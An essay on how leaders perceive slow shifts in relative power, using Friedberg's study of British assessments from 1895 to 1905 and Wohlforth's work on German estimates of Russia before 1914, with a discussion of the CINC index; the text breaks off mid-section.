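# How states perceive gradual shifts in relative power

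## Relative power and the difference between measured and perceived power

Relative power is a state's capabilities compared with those of other states, and scholars often express it as a share of the total. It is one of the oldest explanations of what states do. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998), a survey of the modern literature, still takes his history as the model for work on the subject. Growth and alarm can occur separately, since Athens could have grown for decades before Sparta worried, or Sparta could have feared strength that Athens did not have.

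In peacetime, one state's power relative to another's usually shifts by a fraction of a percentage point a year. Leaders judge these shifts from a few partial indicators, which are single numbers or comparisons that stand in for power, such as exports or the number of battleships. Their judgement affects whether they arm, bargain, retreat, or fight now for fear of being weaker later. Leaders may have the same difficulty judging shifts in power if countries that develop or use artificial intelligence well pull ahead of those that do not.

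Measured power is relative power as scholars calculate it from data, often long after the event, while perceived power is relative power as leaders and their advisers judged it at the time. Perception lag is the delay between a change in relative power and the matching change in leaders' estimates. If a country's relative power starts to fall in 1880 and its ministers do not notice until 1900, the lag is twenty years.

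The historical cases draw heavily on work by two American political scientists. Aaron Friedberg, in *The Weary Titan* (1988), studied the British government of 1895 to 1905 to learn how statesmen become aware of unfavourable shifts in relative power. William Wohlforth, in *The Perception of Power* (1987), compared European estimates of Russian strength before 1914 with scholars' indices, and later wrote a book on Soviet and American judgements during the Cold War.

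### Why relative decline is hard to see from inside

Suppose only two states matter. State A starts with 100 units of capability and grows 2% a year. State B starts with 50 and grows 4%.

| Year | State A | State B | A's lead in units | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 102.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 66.2% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 64.5% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 74.0 | 47.9 | 62.2% |
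| 20 | 148.6 | 109.6 | 39.0 | 57.6% |

After twenty years A has grown by almost half, so a minister who compares the country with its own past will see only growth. Yet A's share has fallen by about nine points, which is under half a point a year. A's lead in units is an even more misleading measure. Each state adds exactly two units in the first year, so the lead does not change, and after five years it has shrunk by less than 1%. An official who watches the lead will see almost no change over those five years, even though A's share drops by more than two points. If both growth rates hold, B draws level after about thirty-six years.

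The slowness follows from the arithmetic of shares. If *s* is A's share and *g* stands for a growth rate, the yearly change in A's share is roughly

*s* × (1 − *s*) × (*g* of A − *g* of B).

With *s* at two-thirds and a growth gap of two percentage points, A's share falls by about 0.44 of a percentage point a year. Because *s* × (1 − *s*) can never exceed one quarter, a two-point gap cannot move the share by more than about half a point a year, however long it lasts. Ordinary good and bad years can easily hide a change that small. If A grows by 5% in one boom year while B grows by 4%, A's share rises, and anyone who wants to believe the decline is over can cite that figure.

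With more than two states, each one competes against the average of all. Doran's *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* sets out a theory of how great powers' shares rise and fall over centuries. Its first principle is that a state's share increases only when the state grows faster than the system as a whole. In the example, the total grows 2.7% in the first year, from 150 to 154, and A's 2% falls short of that. The second, less obvious principle is that even when every state's growth rate stays the same, a rising state's gains in share speed up for a time, then slow down, and finally turn into losses, because shares cannot add up to more than the whole. If a third state, C, starts at 5 units alongside A and B and grows 8% a year, B's share climbs from 32% to about 42% around the fortieth year and is back below 39% by the sixtieth. B grows at 4% throughout, so its own growth does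 not show when its share starts to fall.

Doran concedes that at one kind of turning point, where a rising share stops accelerating, the change is too gradual for contemporaries or later historians to date confidently from the trend. He still holds that governments experience such moments as a shock, because they have projected past gains into the future and must suddenly revise their expectations. He argues that effective intelligence soon reveals the changed outlook. That may be so, but he does not explain which figures reveal the change, or to whom.

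### How CINC is calculated

The most widely used figure for measured power is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The current edition of the data, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022 and covers every state that the Project counts as a member of the international system. The index has six components:

- total population and urban population;
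- iron and steel production, and energy consumption;
- military expenditure and military personnel.

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for an earlier edition, explains how the score is calculated. For each year, the researchers add up each component across all states. They then divide each state's figure by that total, so a country with 300,000 soldiers in a world of 20 million has a share of 0.015. Finally, they average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight. In the codebook's worked example, a state has shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, and its CINC score is 0.031, or 3.1% of the world's capabilities. Without the last share, the average would be 0.022. A state would score 1 only if it held the world's entire total of every component. The highest score on record is that of the United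 States in 1945, according to the help page for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a data set for users of the statistical language R.

Besides equal weighting, the index depends on many choices about the data. The coders count soldiers on 1 January and leave out reserves. They also usually leave out colonial troops under a separate administration, such as the Indian troops under British command that the codebook gives as an example, which matters when using the index to judge British strength around 1900. Where a figure is missing between two known years, they often fill the gap by assuming it changed at a constant rate, so some of the smoothness of long-run shifts in the index comes from their estimates. About 83% of the yearly entries have all six components; for the rest, the score is an average of those the researchers could find.

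Measurement errors can also be large relative to the shifts in power that matter. The Project once corrected a single mistyped entry that had given Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. The correction lowered Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05, and this drop of 0.06 is as much as State A loses in thirteen years.

CINC is still useful because it applies one procedure to two centuries, which no government's files do, and its makers publish their rules and warn users about the quality of the older figures. But it is entirely retrospective. The Project assembled its first data set in the 1960s, so no minister in 1900 or 1914 could have consulted it. Scholars dispute how well it ranks particular countries, and Wohlforth is among its critics.

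### Power as resources and power as getting one's way

CINC adds up resources, but in ordinary speech a powerful state is one that wins its wars and gets what it wants from others. Many scholars have also used the word in that sense. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability of A to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The Correlates of War Project itself defines power as the ability to exercise and resist influence. It distinguishes power from material capabilities and says it did not build the index to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war.

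Measured and perceived power can differ greatly. In *So What About a Power Shift?*, Chan (2014) uses the Vietnam War as his case. The United States could inflict far more casualties than it suffered, but North Vietnam and the Viet Cong were willing to endure more. Hanoi had to make the war burdensome enough that the American public and government doubted it was worth fighting, but it did not have to defeat the American army. Chan also points out that Britain became the leading world power without having the largest population, army or even economy. He attributes its rise to institutions that were good at fostering new technology and leading industries.

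A government must extract a nation's resources before it can use them to win. Fareed Zakaria, one of the scholars whom Rose reviews, calls the part of a nation's power that its government can extract and use "state power". After the Civil War the United States grew into perhaps the richest country in the world, but its presidents had only a tiny central bureaucracy and could not draw men or money from the states and society on any scale. The United States expanded abroad later, in the 1890s, once a stronger executive had emerged. A foreign observer in 1880 who judged the United States by its steel would have reached a very different estimate from one who judged it by its army, and both estimates would have been defensible.

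Wohlforth's reason for defining relative power by resources, which Rose quotes, is that the alternative is circular. If scholars infer the balance of power from who prevailed, they cannot then use it to explain who prevailed. The argument is sound, so this report uses "relative power" to mean capabilities. But leaders care about outcomes, which this definition leaves out. When they discount a rival's large army because its railways are poor or its officers incompetent, they are estimating what the resources would achieve in use, which CINC does not measure. A gap between measured and perceived power may therefore mean that the leaders were mistaken, or that they were weighing something the index omits.

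### From a change in resources to a belief in the cabinet room

Many theories of international politics pass over the gap between measured and perceived power. Structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz founded, explains broad patterns of war and alliance by the distribution of power among states. To explain a particular government's behaviour from that distribution, scholars in this tradition have generally assumed that leaders read it more or less correctly and respond sensibly. Friedberg described rational assessment in such theories as "a reliable but invisible transmission belt" between material change and changed behaviour. He and Wohlforth asked whether this belt exists, and how a change in steel output or population comes to affect what leaders believe.

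A state perceives a shift in relative power through several steps, each of which a historian can examine. Someone has to record the change. Officials have to choose which figures to use and compare them with a rival's, which may be old, secret or false. Someone then has to decide that the new comparison outweighs the old opinion, and the new opinion has to reach the people who make decisions. State A's ministers could fail at any step. Even with perfectly accurate statistics, they could track their lead in units when they should have tracked their share.

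By the time Wohlforth wrote, scholars had spent more than twenty years testing statistically whether an equal or an unequal distribution of power makes war more likely. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey, who created CINC, found that equality was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Wayne Ferris found that it was associated with peace in both, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found no relation. One possible reason for these conflicting results is that the data measure what states possessed, but leaders decided whether to go to war based on what they thought states possessed.

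Friedberg distinguished two existing accounts of how estimates change. On the "calculative" account, power is a stock of commodities that governments count, and they adapt continuously as the count changes. On the "perceptual" account, beliefs stay the same until a crisis or other dramatic event changes them. If the calculative account is right, State A's ministers would lower their estimate by a little under half a point every year, with hardly any lag. If the perceptual account is right, they would keep their estimate at 66.7% for perhaps twenty years and then lower it by nine points in a season. Doran objects to the division. Britain and Germany around 1908, he notes, each needed some idea of how many dreadnoughts (the new all-big-gun battleships) the other had, but could not tell from the number alone what would happen when the fleets met. The objection is fair, but governments could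 combine counting and judgement in very different proportions, and the proportion determines how long the lag will be.

A long perception lag does not prove incompetence, because an official with noisy figures has good reason to wait for more of them before announcing that the country is in decline. *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), a review essay that discusses Friedberg's book, argues that case studies like his can hardly establish that officials revised their estimates too slowly or too fast by the standard of a Bayesian, someone who adjusts beliefs to each new piece of evidence according to the rules of probability. Showing that would require knowing how reliable the officials had reason to think each figure was. The term "perception lag" therefore describes only a delay, and whether a given delay was reasonable needs separate argument.

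Historians also cannot infer beliefs from policy. Friedberg concluded that official assessments are related to reality but not directly determined by it, and that policy is related to those assessments in the same way. A cabinet that does nothing about a rival's growth may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed but lacked the money, the votes or any agreement on what to do. Evidence of perceived power therefore has to come mainly from the memoranda, budget papers and debates in which officials compared their own country with others and gave their reasons.

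## The indicators British leaders used, 1895–1905

Friedberg chose Britain at the turn of the century because, in retrospect, its relative power was shrinking and its leaders argued about this fairly openly at the time. His article *Britain and the Experience of Relative Decline, 1895–1905* (1987) appeared a year before *The Weary Titan*. The ministers he studied separately discussed Britain's place in the world economy, its capacity to pay for defence, its control of the seas and its ability to defend the empire's land borders, which Friedberg calls economic, financial, sea and military power. They made no single estimate of British power. Friedberg examines each kind of power through a policy dispute, because people who argue about a tariff or a shipbuilding budget have to reveal their assumptions.

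### Trade totals and the tariff dispute

In 1903 no government department calculated Britain's gross domestic product. The Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, recorded the value of each year's imports and exports, so arguments about economic power were mostly about trade. The regular returns covered only a short span, and Hansard (1904), the record of parliamentary proceedings, lists the annual trade statement for 1903 as a comparison with only the four preceding years. An official who relied on such a volume could easily have missed a decline as gradual as State A's.

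Unease about German and American competition had been growing. E. E. Williams published a popular polemic, *Made in Germany*, in 1896, and Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* points to other writers at the time who sensed that something was going wrong. On 15 May 1903 the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, turned this unease into a campaign. He wanted Britain to give up strict free trade and favour goods from the colonies, and he hoped that economic union would lead to political and military union, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The Edwardian assault on free trade* explains. The Prime Minister, Arthur Balfour, tried to hold his party together with a compromise that kept free trade in principle but let Britain retaliate against countries that taxed its goods.

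The government began an inquiry, and a press cable of July 1903, headed *Fiscal Enquiry*, summarises the Board of Trade's first return. Between 1881 and 1902 annual imports rose from about £399 million to about £528 million, and exports from about £295 million to about £349 million. Foreign countries, excluding the colonies and India, supplied £116 million of the £129 million increase in imports. A tariff reformer could conclude that foreigners were taking over the British market, while a free trader could reply that the British were rich enough to buy a third more from abroad, and that Chamberlain proposed to tax the suppliers of nine-tenths of the increase.

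The export total was just as ambiguous. It rose 18% in twenty-one years, or less than 1% a year, which was near-stagnation in value. But prices fell for much of the period, so the volume of exports grew faster. Crafts (2020), in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*, puts volume growth at 2.6% a year between 1873 and 1913. At that average rate, the quantity of goods would have grown by about 70% in twenty-one years. Yet this was slower than the 3.5% a year between 1857 and 1873, and the 5.9% in the quarter-century before that. An official could honestly have reported that exports were stagnant, growing well or slowing, and none of these reports would have compared Britain with other countries.

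Balfour tried and failed to set up a royal commission on the tariff question, according to a note in *The foreign policy of a declining power*. The Board of Trade still issued large sets of tables in 1903 and 1904, and later a continuation, *Statistical tables and charts relating to British and foreign trade and industry*, with figures from 1854 to 1908. By then ministers had plenty of figures but did not agree on which of them measured economic power.

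Modern researchers can make the comparison that British leaders could not. The figures in this table come from Crafts. The productivity rates are only roughly comparable, because the American ones are per worker and the others are per hour.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in labour productivity, early 1870s to late 1890s | 1.18% | 1.68% | 2.11% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity, late 1890s to 1913 | 0.84% | 1.89% | 1.72% |
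| Output per person in 1913 (Britain = 100) | 100 | 74 | above 100 |
| Average tariff on manufactured imports, 1913 | free trade | 13% | 44% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing output fell from 22.9% in 1880 to 13.6% in 1913, when Germany's was 14.8%. On average, Britain lost less than 0.3 of a percentage point a year. Crafts takes these shares from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, whose estimates also show the United States ahead of Britain by 1900 and producing close to a third of the world total by 1913. Britain's share of world exports of manufactures fell from 33.2% in 1899 to 30.2% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 22.4% to 26.6%. Anyone who judged industrial strength by exports would therefore have seen a much smaller change than someone who could measure production.

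Trade totals also did not separate older products such as cotton cloth from newer ones such as dyes and dynamos. Germany was pulling ahead in the newer, science-based industries, and people at the time could have counted some signs of this. British inventors received 34.6% of the patents that the United States granted to foreigners in 1883, and Germans received 18.7%. By 1913 the British share had fallen to 23.3% and the German share had risen to 34.0%. In 1910 British universities had about 3,000 students of science and technology, compared with 25,000 in Germany.

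Chamberlain had noticed a real problem, but his remedy would have done little about it. Crafts cites Mark Thomas, who used a model of the British economy to estimate how a Chamberlain tariff introduced in 1907 would have changed employment. Agriculture and textiles would have gained about 195,000 jobs, while chemicals, engineering, and the motor and cycle trades together would have gained about 14,000. A politician who looks only at total trade has no reason to prefer the second group of industries.

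In 1906 the voters defeated the Conservatives. Of the 157 who kept their seats, 109 were committed tariff reformers and only 16 were declared free traders, according to Engelsberg Ideas. The election ended any early prospect of a tariff, and Britain did not become seriously protectionist until 1932. Neither the inquiry nor the election had produced an official estimate of how the British economy compared with its rivals'.

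### How much Britain could afford

Victorian governments had felt safest about their financial power. Otte, in *British World Policy and the White Queen's Memory*, quotes a letter of 1885 in which Lord Salisbury proposed to make Russia spend as much as possible. Salisbury believed that Russia had almost reached the limit of taxation and that a few more steps would push it into revolution. He assumed that every state has such a limit and that Britain was much further from its own than Russia.

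The Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa, made ministers apply the same reasoning to themselves. The war cost more than £200 million. Income tax rose from eightpence in the pound to one shilling and threepence, or from about 3% to about 6%, and the ministers who had imposed that rate regarded it as an emergency measure. In the annual budget, they watched the gap between what existing taxes brought in and what the armed services wanted.

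In December 1903 the new Chancellor of the Exchequer, Joseph Chamberlain's son Austen, warned that Britain could not finance a great war "except at an absolutely ruinous cost". In a confidential memorandum of April 1904 he went further and told his colleagues that the country's financial resources were inadequate for everything they would want to do in imperial defence. Within a few years, the Boer War had overturned decades of confidence in Britain's finances.

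Friedberg considers the conclusion wrong, and the evidence on British wealth supports him. Between 1899 and 1913 the British saved 13.8% of their national output and invested more than a third of those savings abroad. In 1913 they owned foreign assets worth $19.5 billion, compared with Germany's $6.7 billion, and net income from property abroad came to 8.6% of British output. The annual budget reflected this wealth only to the extent that the government already taxed it. Otte points out that the political class was reluctant to reach it by taxing richer people at higher rates.

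A new government soon worked from a different estimate. In 1908 a Liberal Chancellor, David Lloyd George, told the German ambassador that he was ready to spend £100 million to keep Britain's relative superiority at sea, and the following year he proposed steeper taxes on the rich. His remark is weaker evidence than Austen Chamberlain's memoranda, because he wanted to deter a rival, while Chamberlain was writing to colleagues in confidence. Still, national wealth did not grow enough between 1904 and 1908 to explain the difference in tone. The new ministers took a different view of whom the state could tax.

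Austen Chamberlain can be defended with Zakaria's distinction between a nation's resources and the part its government can extract, which applies to Britain as well as to the United States. Chamberlain's party would not tax large incomes heavily, and as Chancellor he may have judged correctly how much it could raise. But he wrote of the resources of the United Kingdom, and colleagues who read this literally would have cut the navy and the army to fit a limit that his own party had set.

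### Counting battleships

In the spring of 1889 the navy's senior officer, Sir Arthur Hood, said in a speech that the fleet was better prepared for war than at any time in twenty years. One member of Parliament raised this in the Commons, and another, Admiral Mayne, asked whether Hood had not also said that the fleet needed a large increase to reach its proper relative strength. The exchange, recorded in Hansard, shows the difference between comparing a navy with its own past and comparing it with its rivals.

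That year the government adopted a rule of the second kind, the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to match any two foreign navies combined. In Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord of the Admiralty, calculates that the fleet will reach this level in 1894, even allowing for the ships that other powers plan to build. The government asked for £21.5 million to meet the standard, and Salisbury, by then Prime Minister, defended the sum in the Lords (Hansard, *Naval Defence Bill*).

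The standard was a far better indicator of relative power than the trade totals because it compared Britain directly with its rivals, and anyone could check it by counting ships, usually battleships. Ministers could also use it to work out how much to build. According to the historian McLay, the conventional wisdom as late as 1907 was that Britain could maintain the standard by building more battleships than other powers. In the debate of 6 May 1889, recorded in Hansard, one critic warned that the programme would raise the value of the fleet in 1895 from £39.5 million to £49.5 million. He argued that a more valuable fleet loses more value each year, so the country would have to spend more permanently just to maintain that value.

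Comparing Britain's fleet with only the two largest rivals also concealed the growth of all the others. Suppose that Britain has 40 battleships, its two largest rivals have 20 each, and the rest of the world has 10. Britain meets the standard and owns 44% of the world's battleships. Now suppose that three more countries build up to 20 each. Britain still meets the standard with 40, but its share has fallen to 29%, counting only these five foreign navies and its own.

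After 1895, Germany, the United States and Japan joined France and Russia as serious naval powers. Admiral Tirpitz secured Navy Laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed Germany to building a battle fleet, and Sandhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* treats those laws as a threat to Britain's traditional superiority. In 1901 Lord Selborne, who had become First Lord of the Admiralty the year before, told the cabinet that he would measure the fleet almost entirely against France and Russia, instead of against whichever two navies were largest. He wanted a reasonable certainty of beating France and Russia rather than equality of numbers for its own sake. He left out the United States, which could outbuild Britain if it chose to.

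The government thus kept the name of the standard but narrowed its meaning. It also let the financial estimate limit the naval one. Selborne's programme for the two financial years after 1904 provided for at most 5 battleships and 8 armoured cruisers, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. He hoped to build fewer to protect national credit.

Britain also brought ships home. In 1905 Balfour told the Commons, as Hansard records, that the navy would stop using St Lucia in the West Indies as a major base. An earlier commission had chosen the island because it was within eighty miles of French naval stations. Torpedo-boats had since made that closeness dangerous, and Balfour did not expect major naval operations there. He presented the change as part of a policy of concentrating the fleet where it could best control a likely enemy.

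In his chapter on the navy, "The Surrender of Worldwide Supremacy", Friedberg asks why the government gave up something so important with so little anguish. The two-power standard partly explains this, because it gave ministers a simple test of naval safety, and after some adjustment they could still say that the fleet passed. Historians disagree about how much ministers were already worried about Germany. For a long time most read the redistribution of the fleet in late 1904 as a response to German shipbuilding, but later historians see it as an attempt to deal with France and Russia more flexibly.

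### Troops for India

Russia had been advancing through Central Asia for decades, and British governments had long feared that it would march on India. The number that stood for military power was therefore the number of soldiers Britain would have to send there. Balfour explained the calculation to the Commons on 11 May 1905, and Hansard gives his reasoning at length. He thought the older fears unreasonable, because no large force could have crossed from the Caspian without railways. But Russia had since built two lines that ended at or near the Afghan frontier. From there he reasoned as follows:

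1. A large Russian army would have to come through Kabul or Kandahar.
2. It could not live off the country. During the eight or nine months of 1879–80 when Lord Roberts occupied Kabul, he had the utmost difficulty in feeding 12,000 British troops.
3. It would therefore have to build a railway as it advanced. The route to Kabul included about 200 miles of mountain, where engineers would have to cut through rock among hostile Afghans. The route through Kandahar was easier to build on but led to a desert beyond the Indus.
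4. The date of the first great battle, and so the date by which India would need reinforcements, depended on how fast each side could lay track.
5. Lord Kitchener, who commanded the army in India, wanted eight divisions from Britain in the fairly early stages of a war, besides replacements for losses. Balfour was confident that India would need no more than that in the first year.

Balfour asked how much of Russia's enormous army could reach the battlefield and be fed there, which was a much more sophisticated test than comparing the sizes of two armies. Its weakness was that Balfour said everything finally rested on the speed of railway construction, but admitted that he had no figure for it and that he, Kitchener and the Indian government had hardly discussed it. The eight divisions therefore came from Kitchener's judgement rather than an estimate of Russian track-laying. London and India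 had to settle such questions by letter, and Balfour thought a fortnight with Kitchener in England would achieve more than months of correspondence.

Eight divisions were a large force for Britain to find. A member in the same debate (Hansard, 1905) put them at 80,000 men and wondered where they would come from. In Hansard's *Military Expenditure of the Indian Empire*, a critic of that spending counted about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers in India, so Kitchener was asking London for more men than the entire British garrison there. *Mr. Balfour and the Invasion of India*, a letter to The Spectator (1905), also disputed Balfour's geography. Britain had guaranteed the territory of Afghanistan's ruler, so it had to defend his border, which lay close to the Russian railheads. The writer thought Britain could not count on the long delay that Balfour expected while Russian engineers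 blasted their way to Kabul.

The estimate had changed because the Russian railways were visible on any map and because the Boer War had strained the army so badly that ministers could no longer leave its size to habit. But the revised estimate still covered only one frontier. Friedberg asks why, despite clear warnings, the government would not think realistically about large-scale land warfare. Part of the answer is in Balfour's speech. He argued that Britain could secure India without conscription, provided that Russia built no railways inside Afghanistan in peacetime, and he wanted Britain to treat any attempt to build them as an act of aggression. He warned that if Russia absorbed Afghanistan, Britain would need a larger army than anyone could contemplate with equanimity. Because a higher estimate would have had such unwelcome consequences, ministers had a strong motive to accept the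 lower one.

### Why recognition was uneven

By 1905 British leaders had become too pessimistic about money and had quietly lowered their ambitions at sea. They had a rough figure for India but no agreement about the economy. Friedberg argues that neither the calculative nor the perceptual account can explain this, because the four estimates did not shift steadily and no single shock changed them all. He found several parallel debates, in which different experts relied on different numbers and mixed calculation with belief.

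Friedberg attributes much of this to organisation. The Board of Trade handled trade, the Treasury the budget, the Admiralty ships, and the War Office and the Indian government soldiers. No one was responsible for combining their assessments. Within a department, those who pushed for a new estimate were usually what Friedberg calls "change agents", middle- and upper-level officials whose views had gradually moved away from the accepted ones. They won a wide hearing only in a severe crisis. A war that alarmed the Treasury and the War Office could therefore leave the estimate of industrial strength almost unchanged.

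Balfour told the Commons that British soldiers and sailors had disagreed since the sixteenth century about whether an enemy could invade England, with the soldiers convinced that it was possible and the sailors that it was not. Earlier governments had referred defence questions to temporary committees, which kept no continuous record. The new Committee of Imperial Defence, a permanent body of ministers and service advisers, made both sides work on the same problem. It assumed that the main fleets were away and that the army at home was as weak as it had ever been during the Boer War, with 17,000 regular infantry and cavalry. It then asked for the smallest force with which a foreign general would attempt to take London. Roberts answered 70,000 men, and thought that even they would have little hope of success. The Committee could then consider whether the ships left in home waters could stop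 70,000 men from landing, and Balfour believed that they could.

Coordination was poor elsewhere. In the same debate the Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, described a royal commission that had tried to find out how many men the country needed for its defence. The Admiralty did not reply. The War Office eventually sent some figures, but within a week or two the commissioners learned that they should not treat them as authoritative. The Committee of Imperial Defence said it was still considering the matter, and the commissioners never got an answer.

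Friedberg's explanation fits this evidence well, but it may overstate the indicators' causal role. He holds that simple numbers misled the people who used them. The naval case suggests that people also adjusted the numbers to suit decisions they had made on other grounds. If Selborne could decide which two powers counted, the two-power standard did not force any conclusion on him. *The foreign policy of a declining power* similarly objects in a note that Friedberg sometimes recognises how elastic the standard was but draws no general lesson from it. He can reply that even an elastic rule limits what people discuss, since they argued about which two fleets to match and did not consider American shipyards.

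### Whether British decline was exaggerated

All this assumes there was a serious decline to notice. Neilson (1991), in *Greatly Exaggerated*, calls Britain's decline before 1914 a myth. If he is right, ministers who did not raise the alarm may have judged soundly, and some of the perception lag that Friedberg found would disappear.

Otte builds on Neilson's argument, adding that historians of decline overstate how far Britain had ever dominated the world, and so also overstate how far and how fast it fell. Britain's power lay in a combination of naval strength, finance, imperial manpower and diplomacy, and in 1901 it was still the only power with a truly global position. Neilson has also complained that scholars read history backwards, like Lewis Carroll's White Queen, who remembers things before they happen. Someone who knows that Britain depended on American loans in 1916 will easily find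 warnings in 1903 that a minister at the time had no reason to pick out. The economic historian Alford sees a similar difficulty in tracing Britain's later economic decline to the years between 1880 and 1914, since it is unclear how and when the decline became fully developed.

The economic record gives Neilson a good deal of support. Crafts finds no massive failure of British growth before 1914. Germany grew faster largely because it started poorer and was catching up, and British output per person was still about 35% higher than Germany's in 1913. Crafts also reports Deirdre McCloskey's estimate that British national income in 1913 would have been at most 3.9% higher if manufacturing abroad had stayed at its 1870 level. Germany accounted for only about an eighth of that, or roughly half a percentage point. Crafts calls the calculation crude, but no plausible correction would make the loss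 from German industrialisation disastrous.

However, McCloskey was measuring prosperity. A German steelworks that takes no customers from Sheffield does not reduce British incomes, but it can still supply armour plate for German battleships. Britain could stay richer per head than Germany and keep growing while its share of world manufacturing output shrank. A minister in 1903 could have correctly concluded that German industry was not making Britain poor, but the trade tables would not have shown him that the balance of industrial strength was shifting.

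Neilson's case is strongest on naval policy. Selborne left the United States out of his calculations, and the war one might have expected from theories of rising and declining powers never came. Britain could have spent enormous sums needlessly trying to outbuild the American navy. Friedberg can answer that Selborne guessed well about American intentions, but that his guess did not make the American navy any smaller. The government also kept the old name for a narrower standard, which made it harder for Parliament to see that the policy relied on this guess.

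Friedberg can also point out that Neilson's argument does not excuse the other estimates. If a royal commission cannot find out how many soldiers the country needs, assessment has failed, whether the country is rising or falling. Nor does Friedberg depict the ministers as "short-sighted blunderers". He admits that he judges them against a future they could not see, and says that they could almost certainly have done worse. Neilson's view even makes the official record on finance look worse, because the stronger Britain was in 1904, the more Austen Chamberlain misjudged it when he told the cabinet that the country could not afford the defence it wanted.

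## How war changed estimates of Russian power, 1904–1914

When Balfour told the Commons in May 1905 how many divisions India would need against a Russian invasion, Russia was losing a war with Japan. The Japanese had taken the naval base of Port Arthur in January and beaten the main Russian army at Mukden in March. About two weeks after the speech, they destroyed the fleet that Russia had sent from the Baltic. Balfour's calculation depended on the railways near the Afghan frontier, which these defeats left intact. German leaders cared more about the quality of the Russian army than about its route to Kandahar, and the defeats soon led them to drop their old estimate of Russian power. A reassessment is an abrupt replacement of an old estimate like this one, usually after a war, a crisis or a change of regime. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* follows the German reassessment from Russia's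 defeat to the summer of 1914, when German leaders feared what Russia would become by about 1917.

### Comparing documents with indices

Wohlforth reasoned that power can affect what states do only through the perceptions of the people who act for them. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins later took up this claim in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior* and built a numerical model of German perceptions. Wohlforth himself collected what diplomats, general staffs and military attachés (officers posted to embassies to report on foreign armies) had written about Russia, to compare with the scholars' indices. He used British embassy dispatches, the published diplomatic papers of Germany and Austria-Hungary, and Russian memoirs and documents, some of them quoted by Soviet historians. He also used a 1968 book by the Finnish historian Risto Ropponen, which he considered the most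 extensive study of how people perceived Russian power in this period.

Contemporary opinions of the balance of power differed from estimates based on statistical indices. An article by Alan Ned Sabrosky, based on the Correlates of War figures, found the great powers still in rough equilibrium in 1905, with the balance tipped towards Russia, France and Britain by 1910. Wohlforth's documents suggest that contemporaries thought the balance was most disturbed in 1905 and only beginning to return to equilibrium in 1910. Doran and Wes Parsons put Russia's low point in 1894, although most accounts describe its strength as rising steadily from the reforms of about 1880 until 1904. They dated Germany's peak to 1902, but Wohlforth thought it more likely fell between 1906 and 1909, when Russia seemed especially weak.

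Part of the discrepancy comes from what CINC counts. A state that mobilises has more soldiers and spends more on them, so Russia's score rose sharply around 1904, as Tessman and colleagues point out. A lost battle lowers the score only if it leaves the state with fewer men or less money.

Documents are also imperfect evidence. The German government published its pre-war papers in the 1920s, when it was trying to rebut the charge that Germany had caused the war. Tessman and colleagues searched a four-volume English selection of these papers and found only 18 comments on Russian power between 1904 and 1913, compared with 52 on British power. Some of the comments are ambiguous. For example, Lord Salisbury argued that Russia was unable to undertake any great enterprise abroad, but he may have meant that it was weak or only that it had too much trouble at home. With so few clear statements, historians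 can be fairly sure which way German opinion moved, but much less sure in which year it did.

### How defeat lowered the estimate

Before 1904 German officials took Russia very seriously. One German assessment from the 1880s, which Tessman and colleagues quote, held that a war of Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia would be "a difficult and indeed an unequal one". When Japan attacked in 1904, the German general staff, like military experts elsewhere, expected Russia to mobilise slowly but eventually win.

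After Russia's defeat, German leaders became uniformly dismissive of Russian power. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who took over the German Foreign Office in 1910, said that "Russia knows that she stands no chance in war against us". By 1910 the war had been over for about five years, so the low estimate had become as settled as the high one it replaced.

Defeat by Japan lowered estimates of Russian power for two reasons. Russia had lost ships, money and trained men, and its government had lost authority and faced a revolution in 1905. Losing to a smaller power also suggested that each Russian division was worth less than foreigners had assumed. Attachés could watch Russia replace its losses, but they could not check the quality of its divisions until it fought again. The evidence from the war was also ambiguous, because the army had fought in Manchuria, at the end of a single railway thousands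 of miles long, and might do much better near Warsaw.

The loss of the fleet had little effect on overall assessments of Russian power. According to *The Perception of Power*, this was because naval observers, though sceptical of Russia's capabilities at sea, did not think a blockade could do the country much harm.

The low estimate of Russian power shaped German policy in the crisis of 1908–09, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Russia objected. Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), an extract from Wohlforth's article, reports the prevailing view in Berlin that no rational Russian would risk war while the army was unprepared and the country internally weak. Chancellor Bülow agreed with the Austrian foreign minister, Aehrenthal, that Russia could hardly pursue an active policy. Russia gave way in March 1909, which must have confirmed that opinion.

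Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote to his Austrian counterpart, Conrad, that the opportunity for war was "unlikely to reappear under such favorable conditions". He seems already to have expected Russia to recover. So even when German estimates of Russian power were at their lowest, Moltke's view of the Russian army at the time is a poor guide to how strong he expected it to become.

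### Weak now, strong later

German leaders judged how strong Russia was, whether it was growing stronger, and how strong it would be in a few years. Their estimate of its current strength hardly changed, but their expectation of its future strength rose. When the First Balkan War raised the possibility of a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary in 1912, the German embassy in St Petersburg, the foreign minister, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the Kaiser all thought Russia too weak to act, according to Roads to the Great War. Most German officials still had a low opinion of its existing forces in 1914.

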